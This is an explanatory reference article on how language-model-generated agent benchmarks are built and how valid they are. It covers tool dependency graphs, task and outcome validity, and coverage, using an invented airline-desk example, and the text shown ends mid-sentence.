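# Validity of agent benchmarks whose tasks are generated by language models

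## How language models write agent benchmarks, and what validity means

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents get work done. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a function that books flights. At first people wrote the tasks, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models to draft the fictional customers, their requests and often the answer key. How far to trust a score on such a benchmark depends on what each step in building it guarantees, which is sometimes less than it seems.

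A tool call is the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance `search_flights(from="Oslo", to="Rome", date="12 June")`. The environment is whatever the calls act on, usually a small invented database and the tools' code. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a call as Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′), where calling tool d with arguments u while the environment is in state s returns feedback f and leaves it in state s′. A search leaves the state unchanged (s′ = s), while a booking changes it by adding a row to the database.

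Many tasks also include a customer, played by a second language model called the simulated user. The simulated user follows instructions that the agent never sees, and gives out details when the agent asks for them. For each task, the benchmark stores the tool calls that count as correct, or their end result, as the gold solution.

Early tests of tool use mostly checked single calls. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from these to tests of whether the agent finished a whole task. An agent can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, but what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. Final-state evaluation therefore compares the database at the end of the task with the one the gold solution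 produces. It ignores most of the conversation, so an agent can search in any order, or search twice, and still pass.

### The older order and its costs

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that later benchmarks extend, is a good example of how people build such tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, designed the databases, tools and company policies by hand and had GPT-4 write code that filled the databases with invented records. A person then wrote an instruction for the simulated user. In one of them the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The answer key holds a single call, which returns the bottle, and two sums of money that the agent has to mention to her.

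To reach that key, the writer ran an agent on the draft instruction, read what the agent had done and tightened the wording, repeating this until only one final database seemed possible. The writer could then copy the agent's calls and correct them instead of writing the key from scratch. For the retail half of the benchmark, the team ran every task more than 40 times and inspected those that agents rarely or never solved. The finished benchmark has 165 tasks.

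The first reason developers give for automating is the labour of writing tasks by hand. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) notes that for each hand-made task, someone has to write the instruction, set up the database, derive the tool calls and confirm that an agent can reach the target state. *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates tests for scientific agents, adds that the need for expert labour makes it hard to keep a benchmark up to date as agents improve.

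Agents improve quickly. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Keren and colleagues measured success rates of 0.82 to 0.94 for Gemini-3-Flash, which leaves little room to distinguish a better agent from a slightly worse one. On the tasks they generated for the same three domains (airline, retail and telecom), Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.28 and 0.61. The drop is evidence that the generated tasks are harder, but it doesn't show that they are sound, because broken tasks would also lower scores.

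Benchmark tasks can leak into models' training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. The best score on it had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these leaks and partly because many of the remaining problems had faulty tests. It now favours tasks that experts write in private, which it acknowledges is resource-intensive. Generating tasks with a language model takes fewer resources. Generated tasks can also leak once they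 are published, but the developer can make new ones.

### Choosing the solution first

Most current pipelines speed up the old routine and also reverse its order. They choose the tool calls first, then write a request that those calls solve, which this reference calls solution-first generation. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) named the writing step back-instruct in *TaskBench*. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is a recent and fairly complete example, with 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, from artist booking to livestock health.

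They start with the tools. For each domain, they work out what kinds of records exist (artists, clients, events, bookings) and which functions a person in that job would need. They then implement the functions as Python code over a mock database, along with policies that govern when each function may run. They derive a tool dependency graph from the functions and policies. Its nodes are tools, and an arrow from one tool to another means that the second can use the first one's output or must run after it.

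Next they sample a path by picking a starting tool and following the arrows. They favour read-only tools when sampling, because people tend to look something up before they change it. To make harder tasks, they join two paths that share a tool, or repeat a section from the middle of a path. The finished tasks average about five tool calls.

The pipeline then generates a task template and a user intent, which must require every tool on the path to reach one coherent goal. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a connected path through the graph may not correspond to anything a real user would ask for. An independent evaluator therefore rates each template for clear motivation, coherence, naturalness, specificity and use of all the functions, and the pipeline discards those below a threshold.

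For each remaining sequence of calls, the pipeline determines whether the user knows each argument or an earlier call returns it. It fills in real records from the database and replays the sequence from the starting state. If every call succeeds and has the intended effect, the calls become the gold solution and the final database becomes the target. A simulated user receives a private handbook with the intent and the facts it may disclose, while the agent under test gets only a short opening request. The agent passes if its changes to the database include all the gold solution's changes.

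Other pipelines vary these steps. *When Tools Fail* (2026) also builds the task graph before the request, but enumerates all the solutions the graph permits instead of storing just one. As a check, a separate model then tries to reconstruct the dependencies between the tools from the wording of the request alone. Keren and colleagues sample sequences of tools from a statistical model and have a language model judge which are plausible. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) samples chains from a graph of 65 financial tools and 288 arrows and generates a request for each, but then has a language model work through the request to produce the full record of calls. Because the answer key comes from a model's own attempt rather than from the sampled chain, trusting it requires a different justification.

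Writing the solution before the request changes where mistakes are likely. When a person writes the request first, it is at least something a person thought of, and the mistakes are likely to be in the tool calls worked out afterwards. When the solution comes first, replaying it proves that the calls run, but not that somebody who hasn't seen the solution would read the request as requiring those calls and no others. Keren and colleagues also favor starting with the solution because authors who start from stories never look at the space of possible tool sequences, so their benchmarks test only the combinations that occurred to them.

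### An airline desk

An invented example will serve for the rest of this reference. An airline desk has five tools. `find_customer` takes a name or e-mail address and returns a customer number. `search_flights` takes a route and a date and returns flight numbers with prices. `book_flight` needs a customer number and a flight number and returns a booking number, which `cancel_booking` needs in turn. `issue_refund` works only on a cancelled booking. The graph has four arrows:

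- `find_customer` → `book_flight`
- `search_flights` → `book_flight`
- `book_flight` → `cancel_booking`
- `cancel_booking` → `issue_refund`

Suppose the sampler picks the short path `search_flights` → `book_flight`. The pipeline might turn it into this task:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Mara Lind, customer number C204, has to be in Rome on 12 June and wants to spend as little as possible. Three flights leave Oslo for Rome that day, all with free seats: F31 at €140, F32 at €165 and F33 at €210. |
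| Opening request | "Please book me the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on 12 June." |
| Kept for later | Mara gives her customer number if the agent asks for it. |
| Gold solution | `search_flights(Oslo, Rome, 12 June)`, then `book_flight(C204, F31)` |
| Target state | One new booking, C204 on F31, and no other change |
| Check before release | Replay both calls from the starting database and confirm that they produce the target state |
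| Scoring | Pass if the agent leaves the database in exactly the target state |

An agent that also looks Mara up with `find_customer` still passes, since a lookup changes nothing.

The sampler could also have drawn `search_flights` → `book_flight` → `cancel_booking` → `issue_refund`. Every arrow on that path is correct, and the calls would replay without an error. But hardly anyone buys a ticket, cancels it and collects the refund in one conversation with an airline, so a model writing a request for this path has to invent a reason for doing so.

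### Task validity, outcome validity, construct validity and coverage

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of validity. A task has *task validity* if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability that the task targets. It has *outcome validity* if the check passes if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an incapable agent solve the task, or when the task is impossible for a capable one. Outcome validity fails when the check passes bad work or rejects good work.

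Hand-made benchmarks violate both definitions too. In τ-bench's airline domain, 38% of the tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Anthropic describes the opposite failure on τ²-bench, where the check rejected a solution from its model Claude Opus 4.5 that used a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected answer.

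Keren and colleagues use "validity" more narrowly, to mean that a program can check the task and that the gold end state is reachable from the task as stated. A task can meet that standard and still contain a shortcut.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where psychologists cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and must infer it from test answers.

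*Coverage* is the share of a stated space that the tasks exercise. The space might be the tools, the arrows, the possible tool sequences, the rules in a policy or the requests that real customers make, so readers can't interpret a coverage figure without knowing which space it refers to. Keren and colleagues choose tool sequences, partly so that superficial differences in wording don't count. Coverage bears on what psychologists call content validity, meaning whether a test represents all the important aspects of what it measures.

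Mara's task shows how a benchmark task can have some of these properties and lack others. It is a fair test of finding and booking the cheapest flight. But if it used the scoring rule in Δτ-Bench, under which the agent's changes need only include the required ones, an agent that booked Mara onto all three flights would pass. The check would then be wrong, even though the task would be as fair as before.

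If the check stays strict but F32 and F33 are deleted from the database, an agent that cannot compare prices passes by booking the only flight left. The check's result is correct, since Mara has her ticket, but the task no longer tests the ability it targets. A gap in the scenario could instead make even a capable agent fail. If Mara's private instructions contained neither a customer number nor the name and e-mail address the airline has on file for her, no agent could book anything for her.

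A benchmark could contain 200 tasks like the original one, with different cities and dates, and have no errors in the tasks or their checks. If the developer published the result as a score for "customer service", it would have poor construct validity, because none of the tasks involve handling complaints, refusing forbidden changes or calming people down. The same score would be good evidence of how well an agent books the cheapest flight on a given day.

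Those 200 tasks cover two of the five tools and one of the four arrows. Adding tasks for the other three arrows would bring coverage of the graph to 100%, but it would not show whether the new answer keys are right. The tasks would also still miss some real requests, because the graph models only the software. For example, no path through these five tools corresponds to a caller's question about whether her dog can travel in the cabin.

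None of this is unique to generated tests. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts code them for signs of construct validity. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier and range from reasoning to code generation, so the review describes language-model benchmarks in general rather than agent benchmarks in particular. The coding also required judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (an average kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

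Even allowing for that, the results are poor. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. People wrote much of this material. Handcrafted items appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks and items generated by language models in 31.2%, and some benchmarks used both.

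Sampling was also a weak point. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

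## Building the tool dependency graph

The tool dependency graph limits which tasks a generator can produce, because the sampler follows only the graph's arrows. The graph can include an arrow between tools that have no useful connection, or omit one between tools that do. Methods of drawing arrows differ in which of these mistakes they tend to produce, and hardly anyone has measured how often the mistakes occur.

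### Matching output types to input types

The approach goes back to TaskBench (Shen and colleagues), which defines a tool graph as G = (T, D). T is a set of tools t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and D is a set of pairs (t_a, t_b), each meaning that t_a depends on t_b. In this notation, the airline desk's arrow `find_customer` → `book_flight` is the pair (`book_flight`, `find_customer`), with the dependent tool first.

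For two of their three tool sets, Shen and colleagues fill D by comparing data types. They add a pair of tools to D if t_b returns the type of data that t_a takes as input. One set consists of 23 kinds of AI model hosted on Hugging Face. A model that transcribes speech returns text and a model that summarises takes text, so an arrow runs from transcription to summary. The rule produces 225 arrows for this set, and 449 for a set of 40 multimedia tools such as file downloaders and video editors.

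This method needs only the documentation of each tool, and anyone who repeats it gets the same graph. Its weakness is that types such as text, image and audio are very broad, so the rule can link two tools because one accepts the other's output, even if nobody would want to pass it on. The rule links 44% of the 506 ordered pairs formed by the 23 Hugging Face tools, and 29% of the pairs formed by the multimedia tools.

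When Shen and colleagues had people check 148 finished tasks, 18 (about 12%) were faulty, and one of the five kinds of fault was an incorrect dependency between tools. In their example, the user wants a more engaging version of a short invitation and some videos that match its sentiment. The stored solution expands the text, analyses its sentiment, and then passes the result to the tool that rewrites articles, which should have received the invitation. The types match because the sentiment result and the invitation are both text. The 12% covers all five kinds of fault, and Shen and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the graph's arrows.

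Narrower types prevent only some errors. Suppose the airline desk's developer distinguishes customer numbers, flight numbers and booking numbers, and both `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund` take a booking number. Type matching then adds a false edge, `book_flight` → `issue_refund`, because a refund works only on a cancelled booking. If `cancel_booking` returns only a confirmation message, type matching also misses `cancel_booking` → `issue_refund`. The refund depends on how the cancellation changes the database, which no data type records.

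### Assuming an order in time

TaskBench's third tool set has 40 tools for daily life, such as shopping, education and travel. Most of them don't feed data to one another, so Shen and colleagues use arrows to show the order in which tools are used. They allow an arrow between any two tools, which gives the graph 1,560 arrows.

The graph has 1,560 arrows, which is 40 × 39, the number of ordered pairs that 40 tools can form. It therefore links every tool to every other tool in both directions. No arrow can be missing, but the graph also excludes nothing, so it carries the same information as a list of the 40 tools. Any of the 2,193,360 ordered sequences of four different tools is a legal chain. Whether a chain makes sense depends entirely on the model that later writes a request for it.

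No one can find the bad chains by running them, because Shen and colleagues wrote the documentation for these 40 services by hand but never implemented the services.

TaskBench samples from all three graphs in the same way, using Sample(G, mode, size) → G_s, where G is the full graph and G_s is the sampled part. The size is between one and ten tools. The mode is a single tool, a chain, or a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which can branch and merge but never loops back. TaskBench draws the three modes in the ratio 3:7:8, so DAGs make up 44% of the samples. G_s keeps the arrows between the chosen tools. The finished tasks average between 3.5 and 3.8 tools.

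GPT-4 then writes a request and a solution that must follow those arrows. One of the automatic checks compares the tools and arrows in GPT-4's solution with those in the sample. This catches a solution that departs from the graph, but a solution that follows a false arrow in the graph passes.

### Asking a model to find the dependencies

Language models can read tool descriptions, so developers can ask them which tools belong together. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 250 tools on 28 live servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to language models.

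The pipeline prompts OpenAI's o4-mini for dependency chains, sequences in which each tool's output serves as the next tool's input. Some of these dependencies are inherent in the tools. The model constructs others to fit a scenario, such as a camping trip that combines park listings, driving distances and weather forecasts. Where a task uses two or three servers, the pipeline emphasises dependencies between servers. o4-mini then writes tasks based on its own analysis.

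A model can identify connections that data types don't express, such as the one between cancelling and refunding. It can also produce false ones, particularly when prompted to link servers that weren't designed to work together. Because the output is a set of chains instead of a complete graph, nobody can check the pairs that o4-mini rejected.

Wang and colleagues check for contrived chains. They score each task from 0 to 10 on whether it can be solved with the tools and on whether it meets a real need, and discard tasks that score below 9 on the first or below 5 on the second. Human inspectors also checked, among other things, whether the dependency analysis was reasonable. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it wasn't, so the accuracy of the dependencies is unknown.

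An error in the dependency analysis can affect scores as well as tasks. In MCP-Bench, a judge model, again o4-mini by default, rates how well the agent handled the dependencies between tools. The judge receives the analysis as a reference, but the agent never sees it. An agent that sensibly ignored a false dependency could lose points for it.

In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model write the entire graph. Their benchmark, GeoPlan-bench, tests planning in remote sensing, the analysis of images from satellites and aircraft. Gemini-2.5-pro receives a list of hundreds of tools with their dependencies and writes a directed acyclic graph for one sub-domain, such as disaster response. Every path from an entry tool to an end tool is a candidate solution. GPT-4o-mini fills in the tools' arguments and writes a question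 that the path answers. One graph for urban planning produced four tasks.

This strategy guarantees that every question has a solution that is a path in the graph. Li and colleagues say this guarantees a valid solution, but the path is valid only if its arrows are correct. Their filters reduced 1,907 questions to 1,244 by checking difficulty, subject matter and duplication, but did not check the arrows. They mention human intervention after critical stages of the pipeline, but give no accuracy for the graphs.

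Running the tools would expose at least some false arrows, because a tool would reject its input. GeoPlan-bench scores only the plan, so no tool runs. The arrows also affect the penalty for leaving out a tool that the stored solution contains, which is larger if that tool has many outgoing arrows in a graph that combines all the solutions.

Requiring a DAG also rules out some real work. An analyst who finds clouds over the area of interest goes back for another image, and a path without loops cannot represent that step. Li and colleagues acknowledge the need to go back, since their own layered agent may have to return to a lower layer when a later step requires more data.

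### Predicting links with probabilities

A model that answers yes or no gives no sign of how sure it is. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolBench*, therefore turn each answer into a probability. They show a Llama model the descriptions, inputs and outputs of two tools and ask whether an arrow should run from one to the other. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score for every candidate. Guo and colleagues take the scores for "yes" and "no", written ℓ_yes and ℓ_no, and calculate

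P(arrow) = e^(ℓ_yes/T) / (e^(ℓ_yes/T) + e^(ℓ_no/T)).

The number T, called the temperature, corrects for overconfidence. If ℓ_yes is 2 and ℓ_no is 0, the probability is 88% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2. The arrow goes into the graph if its probability reaches a threshold τ. Raising τ removes false arrows but also leaves out more true ones.

Guo and colleagues test their method on TaskBench's three graphs, and it is the only one of these methods with a measured accuracy for the arrows. Precision is the share of predicted arrows that are in the reference graph, and recall is the share of the reference graph's arrows that the model predicted. For comparison, the middle column of the table gives the precision of a program that answers yes to every pair of different tools, which always has a recall of 1.

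| Reference graph | Arrows in it | Precision of always answering yes | Model's precision | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 225 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multimedia | 449 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Daily life | 1,560 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

By these figures, the model found about 169 of the 225 arrows on the Hugging Face tools, missed about 56 and added about 40 that aren't in the reference. On the multimedia tools, it missed about 103 and added about 61. That is much better than guessing, but the model missed a quarter of the arrows in both cases.

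The near-perfect result on daily life is worth very little. Every pair of different tools is in that reference graph, so always answering yes would do at least as well. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the strong structural consistency of the dataset, but they also used a threshold of 0.02, so a probability of 2% was enough to draw an arrow. (Their text gives the precision as 0.97, slightly below the figure in their table.)

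The other two results also need careful interpretation, because the reference arrows come from TaskBench's type-matching rule. Guo and colleagues describe these connections as human-verified and treat them as correct. But if the model rejected the arrow from sentiment analysis to article rewriting, a sensible answer would count as a miss. The figures measure how well the model reproduces type matching, and its accuracy on useful dependencies could be higher or lower.

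They also checked whether the probabilities were accurate by grouping pairs with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with the share of its pairs that really had an arrow. The average gap was 0.062 for the Hugging Face tools and 0.112 for the multimedia tools, so a stated 80% might mean roughly 70% or 90%.

The benchmark itself uses a larger graph of 197 tools and 13,137 arrows, about a third of the 38,612 possible. This graph combines TaskBench's tools with others and has no reference graph, so Guo and colleagues give no accuracy for it. Scoring time also grows with the square of the number of tools. Scoring 40 tools took about three and a half hours, and at that pace 197 tools would take more than three days.

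Beam search selects tasks from the graph. Starting from each tool, it extends paths one arrow at a time, adds up the probabilities along each path and keeps only the few paths with the highest totals. This favours arrows to which the model assigns high probabilities, but a path with one improbable arrow can still have a high total. For example, three arrows with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 add up to 2.28, which beats three arrows of 0.75 (2.25). If the arrows are independent, the chance that all three are right is 29% for the first path and 42% for the second, so multiplying the probabilities would reverse the ranking.

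*Agent-World* (2026), which builds tasks to train agents rather than test them, keeps every arrow and gives it a weight. A model assigns a pair of tools a weight of 3 if one needs the other's output, 2 if it can use that output but could also get the information elsewhere, and 1 if the tools are independent. The sampler then walks through the graph at random and is more likely to follow heavier arrows. The arrows of weight 1 keep the walk from getting stuck.

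As with TaskBench's daily-life tools, no arrow can be missing, but here the weights make a sensible step more likely than a random one. How much more likely depends on the number of tools, and *Agent-World* has about ten per environment. If the walk chooses in proportion to the weights, a tool with one strong successor and eight independent ones leads to the strong successor only 27% of the time. Sensible sequences therefore depend mostly on the next steps, in which a model removes redundant calls and checks the logic, and the pipeline runs the remaining sequence.

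### Linking policy rules instead of tools

Customer-service agents also have to follow a company's rules, and a graph of tools gives little information about which rules a conversation will involve. Levi and Kadar's *IntellAgent* (2025) therefore uses the rules as nodes. A language model extracts them from the agent's instructions, rates the difficulty of each, and scores every pair from 1 to 10 on how likely the two rules are to come up in the same conversation. The links represent this likelihood rather than dependence, so a rule about refunds and a rule about cancellations might score 9 even though neither needs the other's output.

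To build a scenario, the algorithm draws a total difficulty at random and picks a starting rule, with every rule equally likely. It then adds more rules, choosing them with probability proportional to their scores and subtracting the difficulty of each from the total until nothing is left. A scenario can therefore combine several easy rules or a few hard ones.

The lowest score is 1, so the sampler can pick any pair of rules, but the scale compresses differences in how often pairs occur. Callers might ask about refunds and cancellations together a thousand times as often as they ask about refunds and travelling with a dog. Starting from the refund rule, the sampler can pick the cancellation rule at most ten times as often as the dog rule, so rare combinations turn up far too often. This may help find an agent's weak spots, but it makes the agent's average score a poorer measure of how it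 handles ordinary calls.

A company could check the scores against its own records of conversations. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, evaluate benchmarks they generated with this pipeline, using the smaller model GPT-4o-mini to assign the scores. They measure whether the tasks are consistent with the policy and how many of its rules the tasks test, but not whether rules with high scores really occur together.

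### Making the graph true by construction

Developers can avoid guessing at dependencies by writing the graph first and the tools afterwards, as FuncBenchGen, a generator of artificial function-calling tests, does. If each function's code follows the graph, the graph has no false or missing arrows. However, it describes software that nobody uses, so its accuracy is not evidence that real tools connect in similar ways.

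Δτ-Bench is a compromise, because its tools are invented but plausible, and the arrows in its graph come from their working code and policies. A successful replay shows that `cancel_booking` can follow `book_flight`, but the call might have worked just as well on a booking already in the database. To find out whether an arrow is necessary, the developer would have to leave out the earlier call and see whether the later one fails.

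For websites, a program can record the connections. In *Graph2Eval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) crawl web pages and turn their buttons, forms and links into nodes. The arrows include navigation between pages, form submissions and the effects of clicks. They criticise an earlier system, TaskCraft, for relying on a language model to judge how tasks depend on one another. Their method improved task consistency by 20% and solvability by 17% on average, compared with generating tasks without a graph. Those figures, which cover document tasks as well as web tasks, support using a graph but don't measure the arrows' accuracy.

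A recorded link is unlikely to be wrong on the day of the crawl, although the site can change afterwards. Missing links are still a problem, because the graph contains only what the crawler reached. Chen and colleagues deliberately keep the crawler away from sensitive and restricted information, which on many sites would include the pages where customers manage their accounts.

### How false and missing arrows affect the tasks

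A false arrow can be detected because it produces a task that someone can examine. If the airline desk's graph contained `book_flight` → `issue_refund`, replaying the path would produce an error because the booking is still active. A pipeline that runs its solutions would discard the task.

The arrow `issue_refund` → `search_flights` is harder to catch. Both calls run, and a customer might want a refund and then a new flight, but the search doesn't use anything from the refund. A request that sounds contrived may still get a low usefulness rating or be rejected by a human reader. If the pipeline neither runs the tools nor checks the arrows, the false step becomes part of the gold solution, and agents that leave it out lose points.

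A missing arrow produces no task, so there is nothing to replay, rate or inspect. For example, a customer calls the airline desk to cancel a ticket and reads out the booking number. The agent should use `find_customer` to establish who is calling before it uses `cancel_booking`. The graph has no arrow from the first tool to the second, because `find_customer` returns a customer number and `cancel_booking` takes only a booking number.

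If every path has to start at an entry tool of the DAG, meaning one with no incoming arrow, it can reach `cancel_booking` only through `book_flight`. Every cancellation in the benchmark is then for a ticket the customer bought earlier in the same conversation, and the ordinary case of cancelling a booking made before the conversation never appears. A sampler that can start at any tool would produce some of these ordinary cancellations, but none in which the agent identifies the caller first, so an agent that lets callers cancel other people's tickets could get a perfect score.

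To find the gap, someone has to check the pairs of tools that have no arrow or compare the graph with records of real calls. Even an audit of every task in such a benchmark wouldn't reveal it. A person who knows the airline business could review all 20 ordered pairs of five tools in a few minutes, but UniToolBench has 197 tools and more than 25,000 pairs with no arrow.

If a pipeline runs its solutions and screens out contrived requests, including too many edges in the dependency graph is safer than including too few. Extra edges use computing time and lead to more rejected tasks, but no later step can restore a task that the graph never allowed. Without those checks, extra edges put more false steps into the answer key.

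## What sampling from the graph covers

Even if the graph has no wrong or missing arrows, a benchmark tests only the paths its sampler draws. Developers summarise how much is tested as coverage, which can be 100% or close to zero for the same tasks, depending on what the developers count.

### From tools to real requests

Tools are the easiest thing to count. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking whether a change has broken an agent, defines tool coverage as

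C_tool = |T_used| / |T|,

the number of tools the agent calls during the tests divided by the number it has. The measure ignores how the agent uses a tool, so one call with a trivial input counts as much as fifty varied ones.

Counting arrows is stricter than counting tools, because a task must use two tools together to cover an arrow. Software testers have long counted how many branches of a program their tests run, and *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) applies the idea to systems of several agents. Its graphs record which tools each agent may use, which it may not use, and which other agents it can delegate to. These become a checklist for the tests, with 403 items for benchmarks that contain 49 agents and 47 tools. A tool dependency graph, however, has no arrows for forbidden steps, so tasks can cover all four arrows in the airline desk's graph without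 checking that the agent refuses to refund an active booking.

A developer can also measure coverage by counting runs of two to four tool calls, or whole sequences of calls. A larger space includes the arguments of the calls and the state of the database. Coverage can also be measured against the requests that users actually make.

Two airline-desk tasks show how coverage falls along this scale. One follows `find_customer` → `book_flight` → `cancel_booking` → `issue_refund`, and the other follows `search_flights` → `book_flight`.

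| Space | Size on the airline desk | The two tasks cover | Can listing every item guarantee coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Arrows | 4 | 4 | Yes, for arrows in the graph |
| Runs of three tools | 3 | 2 | Yes, if there are few tools |
| Whole chains of two or more tools | 9 | 2 | Yes here, but rarely for real tools |
| Chains with arguments and database states | No practical limit | 2 | Only for the kinds of case the developer lists |
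| Requests callers make | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Of the nine chains, four have two tools, three have three tools and two have four tools. This count assumes that a path can start and stop anywhere. If paths have to start at an entry tool, here `find_customer` or `search_flights`, six chains remain. If they also have to finish at an end tool, as in GeoPlan-bench, two remain, both ending in a refund.

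None of the nine combinations contains the ordinary booking in which the agent looks up both the customer and the flights, because no arrow joins those two lookups. A sampler that allows branches can produce it. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business software, picks a tool at random and works backwards through its required inputs. Starting from `book_flight`, this method would collect both `find_customer` and `search_flights`. Allowing branches adds three combinations to the nine, one for each point where the conversation can stop after the booking.

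Because the graph lacks the arrow from `find_customer` to `cancel_booking` described in the previous section, sampling cannot reach two chains, one ending with the cancellation and the other with a refund. A developer who generated the other nine chains would report 100% coverage, although the true figure would be nine out of eleven.

Each chain divides further into cases, depending on the arguments and the database state. When Mara asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, that flight may have free seats, be full, or cost the same as another. There may also be no flight that day, in which case the agent should book nothing. A developer can cover every listed case by writing a task for each, but the list may be incomplete. Even a complete list would not cover everything a caller might bring up, such as a question about her dog.

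Listing every whole sequence of tool calls soon becomes impossible. The airline domain of τ²-bench has 14 tools, so if any tool can follow any other, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of up to 15 calls. Even if only one in a million made sense, 170 billion would remain, and the benchmark has 50 airline tasks. Because tasks cover practically none of the possible whole sequences, developers usually measure how much the tasks differ from one another instead.

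### How often generators reach every tool

A developer can guarantee that the tasks cover every tool by generating tasks for each tool until one passes the checks. Some pipelines do something similar with a running tally. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps one for the parts of a policy manual. Asking a language model to include every tool is less reliable.

In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) generate scenarios without a graph. They give Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the descriptions of a set of tools and ask for scenarios that together use all of them. If the model leaves some out, they list the missing tools in a second prompt and request more scenarios. In six of the seven sets they tried, which had 14 to 56 tools each, the scenarios used every tool. In the seventh, which had 64 tools for the drawing program Illustrator, the scenarios used only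 36 (56%).

Karumuri and colleagues treat this as a possible ceiling for large sets, but Illustrator also had the fewest scenarios. It had 27 for its 64 tools, while the database Redis had 96 for 47 tools. With an average of 3.3 calls per scenario, Illustrator had about 90 calls, or 1.4 per tool, while the other six sets had at least 2.6 per tool. More scenarios might have reached the missing tools, so this one result is weak evidence of where a ceiling lies.

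Most combinations of tools also went untested, despite complete tool coverage. Only 138 of the 337 scenarios used more than one tool. Together they contained 781 different pairs of tools, about 14% of the 5,566 pairs that the seven sets allow if order doesn't matter. Use was uneven too, particularly for the browser-automation tool Selenium, where long scenarios repeatedly used the same navigation tools. Selenium's Gini coefficient was 0.676, where 0 means every tool is used equally and values near 1 mean a few tools receive almost all the calls.

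Random sampling can miss a tool even in a small set. Gallot and Jourdain, in *De l’outil au scénario*, generated tests for an agent with seven tools from the French weather service Météo-France. They started from a graph that connects everything, removed the transitions that make no sense, and had a language model assign probabilities to the 57 that remained. The result is a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. A walk through the chain also returns to the user between calls, and ends when the conversation ends.

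The 50 finished tasks covered six of the seven tools. The seventh, a glossary of weather warnings, had only a 0.04 probability of being chosen after a user's turn. With one draw per task, 50 tasks would miss such a tool 13% of the time, and a benchmark would need 74 tasks for a 95% chance of including it. Walks with several user turns give the tool more chances to be chosen. The pipeline also had 500 candidate paths, and at 4% about 20 of them should have started with the glossary. Reserving one task for each tool might therefore have covered all seven, if the glossary task passed the later checks.

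A developer has to count coverage after filtering, because a critic model rejected 85 of the 135 attempts to turn a path into a scenario. Some paths fail because the chain has no memory. Once an agent has a town's coordinates, it has little reason to look them up again, but the chain assigns that step the same probability as before. A path can therefore make no sense as a whole even if each step does, and this problem is worst in long paths. Gallot and Jourdain acknowledge that their sampling offers no formal guarantee of realistic coverage.

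### Learning which sequences make sense

Keren and colleagues designed their method, TASTE, to widen coverage. It has no dependency graph, so any tool can follow any other, and the sampler learns from a language model's judgements which continuations are sensible. It chooses each tool based on the previous two, one more than the Météo-France chain uses.

Training starts with the gold solutions of the hand-made τ²-bench tasks and continues for 3,000 attempts. In each attempt, the sampler draws a length of at most 15 calls and builds a sequence one tool at a time. Gemini-3-Flash judges whether a realistic scenario could lead to that sequence. If one could, every run of three tools in the sequence goes into a table of plausible runs, C⁺. If not, Gemini-3-Flash flags the offending calls, and only the runs that end in those calls go into a second table, C⁻. The sampler skips duplicates.

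Let c be the last two tools and t a candidate for the next one. The plausible table gives t the score

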